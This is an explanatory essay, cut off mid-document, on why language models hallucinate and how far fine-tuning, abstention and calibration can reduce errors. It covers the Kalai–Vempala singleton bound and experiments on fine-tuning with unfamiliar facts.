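# Fine-tuning, feedback and the limits of correcting errors in language models

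## What it would mean for a language model to converge on correct answers

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history and software. Many of the answers are right, but some are false, and the wording seldom shows which, because a model can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. When a model presents a plausible false statement as fact, researchers call it a hallucination.

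Developers correct a language model by finding questions it gets wrong and training it further to answer them correctly. They then release a new version and repeat the process with its mistakes. One might hope that each round leaves fewer errors than the last, and that enough rounds would leave none.

Some people in the industry talk as though language models had already converged on correct answers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in a CNBC interview in February 2026 that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating". The technology news site The Decoder disputed this in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself*, arguing that hallucinations are a by-product of the probability-based design of language models and that no patch will remove them. Huang had earlier been more cautious. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says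 solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*, he thought that people still could not fully trust AI's best answers and that a solution would need more computation.

Neither position is convincing as it stands. A remark in a television interview doesn't show how often models hallucinate, and The Decoder itself acknowledged that Huang may have meant only that hallucinations had become rare. But the appeal to probability is also weak, because a model that puts 99.9999% of its probability on the right answer is as probabilistic as one that guesses, and far more reliable. Whether correction can make a model that reliable, and on which questions, depends on how the correction works and what counts as success.

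### How developers train and correct a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict each next word in a large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. In symbols, it reduces the sum of $-\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$ over the whole text, where $w_t$ is the word at position $t$. The procedure is the same whether or not the text is true.

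Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its weights again. Post-training is developers' name for all the fine-tuning stages between pretraining and release. In the simplest kind, people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer then fine-tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a piece of code with tests, the developer can use a verifiable reward, which depends on whether the answer passes the check and not on human preference.

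Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence, stated or implied, and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence in each, about eighty are correct. A well-calibrated model can therefore still make errors, but a developer can limit these errors by having the model abstain whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. The model will then also withhold some answers that would have been right.

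Suppose a user complains that a model gave the wrong year for a minor composer's death. The developer begins the correction loop by sampling answers to this question and many like it, usually several times each, because the model draws its words at random according to their probabilities. In ten samples, the model may answer 1871 eight times and 1874 twice.

Next, the answers have to be judged by a person, by a program that compares them with a reference, or by another language model. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and allows four verdicts. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply that admits uncertainty counts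 as not attempted. The researchers chose this grader because it agreed with human graders better than the other models they tried, but it can still make mistakes. A mistaken verdict in a test spoils one score, but in training it does more damage because the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

The developer then updates the weights to make answers the judge approved more probable and rejected ones less probable. The weights that produce the composer's dates also contribute to answers on every other subject, so correcting one answer can disturb others. The developer therefore tests the new version on questions not used in training before releasing it. Even a perfect score is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that errs on 0.3% of questions has about a one in twenty chance of answering 1,000 randomly chosen ones correctly. After release, users ask new questions, some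 of which expose new errors, and the process starts again.

A little arithmetic shows what the hope of reaching zero takes for granted. Say that 10% of a model's answers are wrong and that every round removes half of the errors that remain. The rate falls to 5%, then 2.5%, and goes on towards zero. Now let each round also break some answers that used to be right, adding new errors equal to 1% of all answers. The rate goes 10%, 6%, 4%, 3%, 2.5%, and settles at 2%, where every round creates as many errors as it removes. In general, if a round removes a fraction $f$ of the existing errors and adds a share $r$ of new ones, the error rate after round $k+1$ is

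$$e_{k+1} = (1-f)\,e_k + r,$$

and it levels off at $r/f$. This level is the error floor, the rate at which further rounds of the same correction stop helping.

The error rate can level off above zero even when repairs cause no new errors. The easy errors tend to go first, so later rounds may catch a smaller fraction of what is left. If the first round removes half of the errors, the next a quarter of what remains, the next an eighth and so on, a starting rate of 10% never falls below about 2.9%. These figures are invented, but researchers can measure how much damage each repair does and whether the errors that survive are harder to remove than those already gone. Much of the disagreement about correction is about these two questions.

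### Two meanings of "infallible"

An infallible model might be one that answers every question correctly, or one that never asserts a falsehood. The second standard is much weaker because it lets the model decline to answer. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would meet this standard but be useless.

A model that always abstained would do rather well on some tests. Jackson and colleagues score models on an index from −100 to 100 that adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer and gives nothing for an abstention. They note, as a limitation of the index, that such a model would score 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, because only three gave more correct answers than incorrect ones.

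Some real models decline to answer many questions. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge about people, places and other entities, GPT-5-Mini declined 49.67% of the questions and the open model GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93%. The paper warns that abstaining this often can severely limit a model's usefulness, and it recommends that a model that declines at least tell users where they might find the answer.

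That advice carries a risk, because a model that declines a question may still say something false in the rest of its reply. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that do not exist, where the right response is to say so or to decline. In 23 of the 64 abstentions reviewed (35.9%), the model also made specific factual claims about related concepts. A check against web sources found false information in 11 of those 23 replies, or 17.2% of the 64. The sample is small, but it shows that counting abstentions as error-free understates a model's errors, and that abstaining is not enough to keep a model from asserting falsehoods.

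Questions about things that do not exist also complicate the stronger demand. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, separates questions that a model should answer from questions that it should decline. A model can answer the first kind correctly, answer it incorrectly or abstain needlessly, but any answer it gives to the second kind is wrong. A model that handled every question correctly would therefore decline some questions, and it would have to identify exactly which ones.

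Alan Turing considered the choice between giving no answer and risking a wrong one in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about a planned electronic computer. He was responding to an objection to the idea of intelligent machinery. Logicians had shown that for certain logical systems no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. A machine built to do this must therefore sometimes fail to answer, whereas a human mathematician, according to the objection, would look for new methods of proof and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could be made to give occasional wrong answers instead of none, and mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (reprinted in *The Essential Turing*, 2004).

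Turing's sentence was about problems that no fixed procedure can settle, which don't include questions such as when a composer died. He immediately added that the theorems don't determine how much intelligence a machine may display if it doesn't claim to be infallible. He also thought that a machine would need contact with human beings to adapt to their standards, which roughly describes what developers now do with human feedback.

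### Three meanings of convergence

Convergence on correct answers is a property of a sequence of model versions, one for each round of correction. Let $e_k(x)$ be the probability that the version after round $k$ gives a wrong answer to question $x$. "Converge" could mean at least three things.

In the most modest sense, a model converges when its errors disappear from a fixed list of questions, so that after some round $e_k(x) = 0$ for every $x$ on the list. This is certainly possible, since a developer could store the right answers in a table and have the program look them up. But it is of little use unless users ask the questions on the list, and some answers, such as the name of a country's prime minister, go out of date. By itself, a perfect score on a public test shows little more than convergence in this sense.

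A more useful aim concerns typical questions. Let $D$ describe how often users ask each question. Convergence then means that the average error on questions drawn from $D$ tends to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\,e_k(x)\,] \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty.$$

No version in the sequence needs to be perfect. A question that one user in ten million asks can stay wrong permanently with almost no effect on the average. A service that answers a billion questions a day with one error per million still gives a thousand wrong answers daily. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it might not be for a person who relies on one of those answers. The average also depends on $D$, which changes as people who find a model reliable on easy questions start asking it harder ones.

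In the most demanding sense, a model converges on correct answers if some version of it makes no error on any possible question, so that $e_k(x) = 0$ for every $x$. One question that every version gets wrong is enough to rule this out. A program that always says "I don't know" meets the standard if the model only has to avoid falsehood. If the model has to answer everything, the possible questions include the ones in Turing's lecture about which formulae are provable, and no computer program gets all of those right. Several theorems about the inevitability of hallucination apply at this level of generality, and by themselves they don't establish how low the error can go on the questions people usually ask.

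### Three measures of error

Three measures are enough to follow whether rounds of correction are working. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The wrong-answer share is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. The hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues define it, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It shows how often the model gives a false answer when it lacks the right one. (They count partially correct answers in that denominator too; the example below has none.)

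If a model is asked 1,000 questions, answers 600 correctly and 100 wrongly, and declines 300, its accuracy is 600/1,000, or 60%, and its wrong-answer share is 100/1,000, or 10%. Its hallucination rate counts only the 400 questions it did not answer correctly, so that rate is 100/400, or 25%. The table compares this model with three versions that further training might produce.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share |
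|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 100 | 300 | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Guesses where it used to decline | 680 | 320 | 0 | 68% | 100% | 32% |
| Declines more often | 600 | 20 | 380 | 60% | 5% | 2% |
| Knows more | 800 | 80 | 120 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

The version that guesses looks like an improvement if accuracy is the only measure, although it makes more than three times as many false statements. The version with more knowledge makes fewer false statements than the original but has a worse hallucination rate, because the number of questions it cannot answer has fallen by a larger proportion than its errors. Real models with the same accuracy can also differ in how many false statements they make. In the 2025 results of Jackson and colleagues, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81% respectively. Those rates imply that Grok 4 answered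 about 39% of all the questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%.

A user who already has an answer may also want to know how often the model's answers are wrong. The original model in the table gave 700 answers, of which 100, or about one in seven, were wrong. *Know Your Limits* uses "coverage" for the share of questions a model answers, which is 70% here. A low share of wrong answers may simply reflect low coverage.

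Researchers define accuracy and hallucination rate in different ways. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as accurate, so a program that always declines would score 100% on one of its tests, where all 100 questions call for abstention. *KGHaluBench* reports hallucination rates of 30.00% and 58.67% for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These are shares of all responses, so they are wrong-answer shares in the sense used here. Both models matched the reference descriptions 38.80% of the time. As shares of the remaining 61.20% of responses, their errors give hallucination rates of 49% and 96%.

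## Why errors remain after pretraining

Pretraining leaves errors in a model before a developer starts correcting it. Some come from false statements in the training text, which the model learns to reproduce just as it does true ones. Cleaner text would reduce these errors. But a model trained only on true text would still produce falsehoods, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower limit on how often.

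One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a post about what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, where and why. People write many such posts, so a model that predicts text well must give such sentences some probability. When the model generates one itself, it has no information about who ate what, and an invented lunch is nearly always false. Kalai and Vempala showed that the rate of such falsehoods is at least close to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If half of the lunch posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of the lunches in the model's posts should be false.

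Their proof covered models that generate text without a question and never decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to questions and abstentions, and derived it from a more general result about classification. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, DOI 10.1038/s41586-026-10549-w). Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The new title refers to the article's other argument, about scoring rules that reward guessing. That argument doesn't affect the proof.

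### From classifying statements to generating them

The general result rests on the idea that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A finite set of plausible statements consists of the valid ones, $V$, and the errors, $E$, with sizes $|V|$ and $|E|$. For birthdays, $|E|$ is far larger than $|V|$, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones (ignoring leap years). The training text follows a probability distribution $p$ over these statements, which assigns zero probability to errors. The pretrained model is another distribution, $\hat p$. Its error rate, $\text{err} = \hat p(E)$, is the probability that a statement it generates is an error.

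Now set a test of recognition. Half of the test items come from the training distribution and are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test, since it assigns a probability to every statement: count a statement as "valid" if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and as "invalid" otherwise. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where the subscript stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

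$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. If $T$ is the set of statements above the threshold, then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the gap between how often the model generates statements from $T$ and how often the training text contains them.

The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. A false statement above the threshold appears in the test with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. Each misclassification of this kind therefore adds more than twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

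Suppose instead that valid statements lie below the threshold. Twice their weight in the test equals the probability that the training text gives to statements below the threshold. The model generates such statements with the same probability, to within $\delta$. It gives each valid one a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones together account for at most $|V|/|E|$. Everything else the model generates from below the threshold is false. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

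Suppose the training distribution covers the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often, and the training data includes 800 of them. The model reproduces those 800 dates correctly and spreads its guesses about the other 200 people evenly over 365 days. There are 364,000 possible false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each guess about an unfamiliar person has probability 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all 200 unseen true dates. These make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. The model and the training distribution both give 80% of their probability to the 800 familiar dates, so $\delta$ is zero. The theorem then gives a lower bound on the error rate of 20% − 0.27%, or about 19.7%. The actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

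### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model can avoid all errors if $\delta$ is allowed to be large. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. It never errs, but it recognises almost no valid statements. The model always produces a sentence that rarely appears in the training text, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the inequality still holds.

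Pretraining works against such a gap. It minimises the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text, and a simple adjustment would reduce this loss whenever $\delta$ is not zero. Multiply the probability of every statement in $T$ by a factor $s$, then rescale so that all probabilities again sum to one. The loss becomes

$$L(s) = L(1) - p(T)\log s + \log\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s = 1$ is $\hat p(T) - p(T)$, whose size is $\delta$. If the model generates statements from $T$ too seldom, raising $s$ slightly lowers the loss. If it generates them too often, lowering $s$ does. A model at a minimum of the loss therefore has $\delta = 0$, as long as the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

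That condition is plausible for a large network, and it is a weak requirement. A model that gave every statement the same probability would also have $\delta = 0$, despite having learned nothing. The direct evidence for the condition is weaker than the theoretical argument. Both papers on the theory before the *Nature* article reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show that it was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. But the plots show its confidence in the options of a multiple-choice test, and Kalai and Vempala point out that this is not the calibration in their theorem.

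### Facts that follow no pattern

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A birthday is an arbitrary fact because no rule connects it with anything else in the training text. The formal version is a set of questions, each with one correct answer drawn uniformly at random from a list of candidates. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes says "I don't know", which also counts as valid. A model can learn an answer only by reading it in the training text.

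The error rate then depends on how many answers the model has not read, which can be estimated well from the training data. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. (Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate.) If the rate is 20%, a training example removed at random has a 20% chance of holding the only mention of its fact, in which case a model trained on the rest would never have seen that fact. The next new example should have about the same chance of containing a fact that is absent from the training data. The estimate goes back to Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

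For an unseen question, the model's probabilities can't depend on the right answer. One may as well imagine that nature picks the answer after training has finished. The expected misclassification rate on such questions is then one half, however clever the training algorithm, and the factor of 2 in the general inequality turns that half into the whole unseen share. With the error terms written out, any algorithm satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

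$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The constant 35 is a rounding. According to the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the numerator is $6\ln(300N)$, and $6 \ln 300$ is about 34.2.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the terms are:

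| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | given | 20.00% |
| Few wrong answers | 2/364 | 0.55% |
| Finite sample | (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 | 1.46% |
| Lower bound | 20.00% − 0.55% − 1.46% | 18.0%, minus δ |

The *Nature* article leaves out these corrections when it states that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The corrections matter more for smaller datasets. With one million examples, the finite-sample term alone is 11.8 percentage points and the bound falls to 7.7%. With 100,000 examples, the bound is below zero and gives no information. This drop is a weakness of the proof and doesn't mean that a model trained on less data would make fewer errors.

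The theorem also gives an upper bound for a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has read and otherwise guesses evenly. With 99% probability, this model's error rate is at most $\text{sr} - \text{sr}/(\max_c|E_c|+1) + 13/\sqrt N$, which is 20.1% in the birthday example. The lowest error rate a perfectly calibrated model can achieve in that example is therefore between 18.0% and 20.1%. In the terms used earlier, these percentages are wrong-answer shares, not hallucination rates.

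Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A calibrated model learns how often "I don't know" follows a given question in the text and gives that answer equally often. If the question asks for a date, the model gives one the rest of the time, whether or not its training text included the right one. The people who wrote the text said "I don't know" when they lacked the answer, and the questions they couldn't answer differ from the ones the model can't answer.

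The theorem assumes that the training text consists of ideal dialogues about the same questions that the model later faces, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors where the assumption fails. But there could also be fewer errors if users mostly ask about people whom the text mentions often, because fewer of their questions would then concern unseen facts than the singleton rate implies. The bound applies to the average error over one distribution of questions, which may differ from the questions a product's users ask.

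### Spelling, counting and citations

Models also learn spelling from text, yet they rarely misspell. A few regularities separate "Greetings" from "Greatings", and every page of the corpus repeats them. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so the dates of a thousand people don't restrict the date of the next one. They therefore have a very high Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of items that a family of rules can label in every possible combination. Capitals of countries are as arbitrary as birthdays, but nearly all appear many times in the corpus. Their singleton rate is about zero, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors, and models rarely make them.

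Models miscount letters for a different reason. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The rule is simple, but the model receives the word as fragments (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and reliably gets the correct answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore call this a poor-model error, a term that covers both models of a kind that can't represent a pattern well and models that could represent it but fit it badly.

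A trigram model, an older kind that predicts each word from the two before it, can't represent some simple patterns. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only the words "out of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, its error rate is at least one half. The bound for this case has no $\delta$ in it, because the model must choose one of the two answers. Changing the model's calibration wouldn't help, but a model that used more of the preceding words could easily choose correctly.

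The singleton rate can't account for false citations. Authors publicise their work, so a typical article appears on personal pages, in indexes and in other papers' references. The singleton rate for articles should therefore be low, yet models became notorious for inventing references. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title alongside everything else it has to encode, and that looking titles up in a database would help even if the database held nothing beyond the training data.

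Models also make mistakes when they have the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described two similar scientists in one paragraph, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which one the paragraph fitted. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% when the models had to recall the facts about the two scientists. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked only about the deciding fact.

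Hu and colleagues' other examples require hardly any knowledge. Many models, for instance, advise walking when someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away. The researchers attribute such answers to associations that were frequent in pretraining, such as the one between short distances and walking. Their theorem assumes that the question itself doesn't shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. But the test results don't depend on that assumption, and they show that supplying missing facts would leave some errors in place.

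### Testing the singleton bound

Only a few companies can count the singletons in a commercial model's training data, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small datasets in which they could count them. In the simplest, each fact was a row of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 rows and had each model generate another 10,000. Such a model can easily join the first half of one film's row to the second half of another's.

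Miao and Kearns varied how often facts repeated, which moved the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. The share of false rows rose with it in a roughly straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. That is only about half the rise in the singleton rate, but the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. They did not check the inequality strictly because the exact relationship shifted with the model and the data, so the experiment supports the direction of the theory more than its numbers.

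The researchers then held the singleton rate fixed and deliberately made calibration worse. Counting 312 of the 5,000 training rows (about 6%) one extra time halved the share of false rows in some cases. Counting every row an extra time changed nothing, because the proportions stayed the same.

The same idea had mixed results in neural networks. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four small models (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2) on made-up biographies with seven attributes, such as birth date and employer. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40% in the smaller T5 model, at a singleton rate of 27.65%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

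The paper says the gain came "without sacrificing accuracy", which is true compared with when the repetition began, but accuracy on direct questions kept improving without the repetition. The repeated examples made the model more likely to talk about what it had learned well, which does little to help someone who asks for a particular person's birthday. The models were also small and trained on formulaic text. The paper lists an A.K. of OpenAI and an S.S.V. of Georgia Tech as reviewers, which match the initials and affiliations of the two people who first proposed the theory.

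### How fine-tuning can escape the bound

The theorem applies to calibrated models, and calibration results from the pretraining loss. Fine-tuning has other objectives and can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala warn that their title does not mean hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

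In the invented example of 1,000 birthdays, suppose the model says "I don't know" instead of guessing about the 200 unfamiliar people. Its error rate drops from 19.9% to zero. It now puts 20% of its probability on a sentence that never appears in the training text, so $\delta$ is 20% and cancels the 20% from misclassification. Fine-tuning that rewards saying "I don't know" would not undo this change, but pretraining would, because the text contains those 200 dates and the loss is very high when a model gives them almost no probability.

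Calibration here means agreement with the training text, which is different from the agreement between confidence and correctness defined earlier. The model that declines to guess about 200 people no longer imitates its training text, but it can still report accurately how sure it is of each date.

However, losing calibration does not guarantee fewer errors. A model that gave 1 January as the birthday of every unfamiliar person, with full confidence, would be badly calibrated in both senses and wrong almost as often as before. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that post-training often pushes models in this direction by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer.

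Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked which departures from calibration help. They call a model innovative if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, including that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, an innovative model almost certainly hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. Nearly everything it adds is false, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the model can't tell them apart. More training data doesn't help as long as the model remains innovative. The only way to eliminate hallucinations in this setting is to repeat what the training data contained.

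This restriction doesn't cover everything a model writes, because the assumption about unseen statements fails wherever there is a rule to learn. A model that has learned to add can correctly state a sum that nobody has written down. For birthdays, it is reasonable to require a model to give the date if it was in the training data and otherwise decline. To do this, the model in the example has to distinguish the 800 people it has read about from the 200 it hasn't, and the proofs don't settle whether fine-tuning can teach a real network to do so.

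## Correcting a model with examples and edits

The most direct way to correct a wrong answer is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the right one. The training example for the composer whose death the model misdated is the user's question followed by the right year.

The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it counts only the words of the answer. It falls whenever the right year becomes more probable, whatever change in the weights caused this. If the composer's dates appeared often in the pretraining data, a small adjustment can strengthen an existing association. If they never appeared, nothing in the question points to the right year. Training can still store this year for this composer, but it can also lower the loss by making any plausible year more probable after questions about a composer's death. This second change helps on many training examples at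 once and carries over to composers who aren't in the training set. The model then gives a year whether or not it has any information about the right one.

By 2023 several researchers, including John Schulman of OpenAI, had suggested that fine-tuning might teach models to hallucinate in this way. Testing this requires knowing which training examples contain facts that are new to the model.

### Teaching facts the model has not learned

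Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran such a test on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They generated questions from the database Wikidata and put each one in ten prompts, each beginning with a different set of four sample questions and answers. For each prompt, they recorded one answer produced by always picking the most probable next word and 16 answers drawn at random. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four groups.

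| Group | Most probable answer | Random answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

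The researchers then built training sets of equal size, varied the share of Unknown facts in them, and trained the model for up to 50 passes through the data. The test questions were about other facts, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

The model learned the facts in the first three groups quickly and the Unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on fresh questions peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. Up to that point the Unknown examples did no harm, and leaving them out gave almost the same accuracy. With further training the model learned them too, and its accuracy on fresh questions fell. A simple formula fitted the results well:

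$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the examples of each kind that the model has learned so far. If half of the training set is Unknown, learning all of that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. The measured fall, from the best point to the end of training, was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

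The damage was worst when every training example was Unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the model had previously answered correctly every time, then fell from 95.6% at the best point in training to 55.8% at the end.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or filtering out the Unknown examples. Both remedies protect what the model already knows only as long as it doesn't learn the missing facts, so they don't help a developer who wants to teach it those facts. They suit a developer who wants to change the style or format of its answers. According to the paper, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models took a similar approach and kept their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

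Fine-tuning worked best on facts that the model already got right some of the time. Training only on MaybeKnown examples gave the highest overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown examples, and most of the gain came on other MaybeKnown questions. A fact is WeaklyKnown if the model sometimes gives the right answer but its most probable answer is always wrong. For example, a model might give the year of a composer's death correctly as 1874 two times out of ten and answer 1871 the other eight, with 1871 always its most probable answer. Training to the end on WeaklyKnown examples alone lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown questions from 95.0% to 73.5%.

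These results come from one model and from questions whose answers are a few words long. Later experiments on other models, described below, reproduced the main effect.

### Changing the answers on unfamiliar questions

A developer can also keep the Unknown questions and change their labels. Gekhman and colleagues took the training set that was half Unknown and replaced each Unknown answer with "I don't know". They report accuracy only on the questions that the model then attempted, but their figures also give the shares of all test questions:

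| Label on Unknown examples | Stage of training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Best point | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answer | End | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Best point | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | End | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The new labels cut the share of wrong answers by more than half and kept it from rising with longer training. They also lowered accuracy at the best point by about seven percentage points. More than a fifth of all answers were still wrong, so the model had learned only roughly which questions it could answer correctly.

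*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why the labels matter so much. When a model can't connect a training question with its answer, it can still reduce the loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. The best it can do without using the question is a "blind guess", the single distribution $P$ that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the sum of $-\log P(s_i)$ over the answers $s_i$, so the blind guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency in those examples. If three in ten of them carry the label "I don't know", the blind guess gives "I don't know" a probability of 30%. Kang and colleagues propose that a model falls back on this distribution when a user asks it something unfamiliar.

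The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, using multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one training set, the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while the familiar questions were unchanged. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

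Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar ones. The model learned to decline unfamiliar questions while still answering familiar ones. When they used the same number of these labels but didn't match them to the unfamiliar questions, the model declined familiar questions about as often as unfamiliar ones. The labels therefore have to fit what each model knows. Examples prepared for one model may teach another to decline questions it could have answered, or to guess when it should decline.

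A reward model used in a correction loop can have the same problem. It has to score claims it can't check, and Kang and colleagues found that its scores for unfamiliar claims also follow the labels in its training data. They compared two reward models for biographies and plot summaries, both built on Llama 2 7B. One learned from answers written by GPT-3.5, which included true statements about matters unfamiliar to Llama, and it scored unfamiliar claims far too highly. The other learned from Llama's own answers. Since Llama mostly gets unfamiliar matters wrong, this reward model learned to score unfamiliar claims low.

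The researchers then used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. In biographies, 47% of the claims were true after supervised fine-tuning alone, 53% after training with the first reward model and 64% after training with the second. In plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. Much of the gain came from leaving out doubtful detail. When asked about the old puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the model with only supervised fine-tuning described a yellow, furry dog called Sam, while the model trained with the second reward model mentioned only short films with puppets.

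### Forgetting as damage to stored facts

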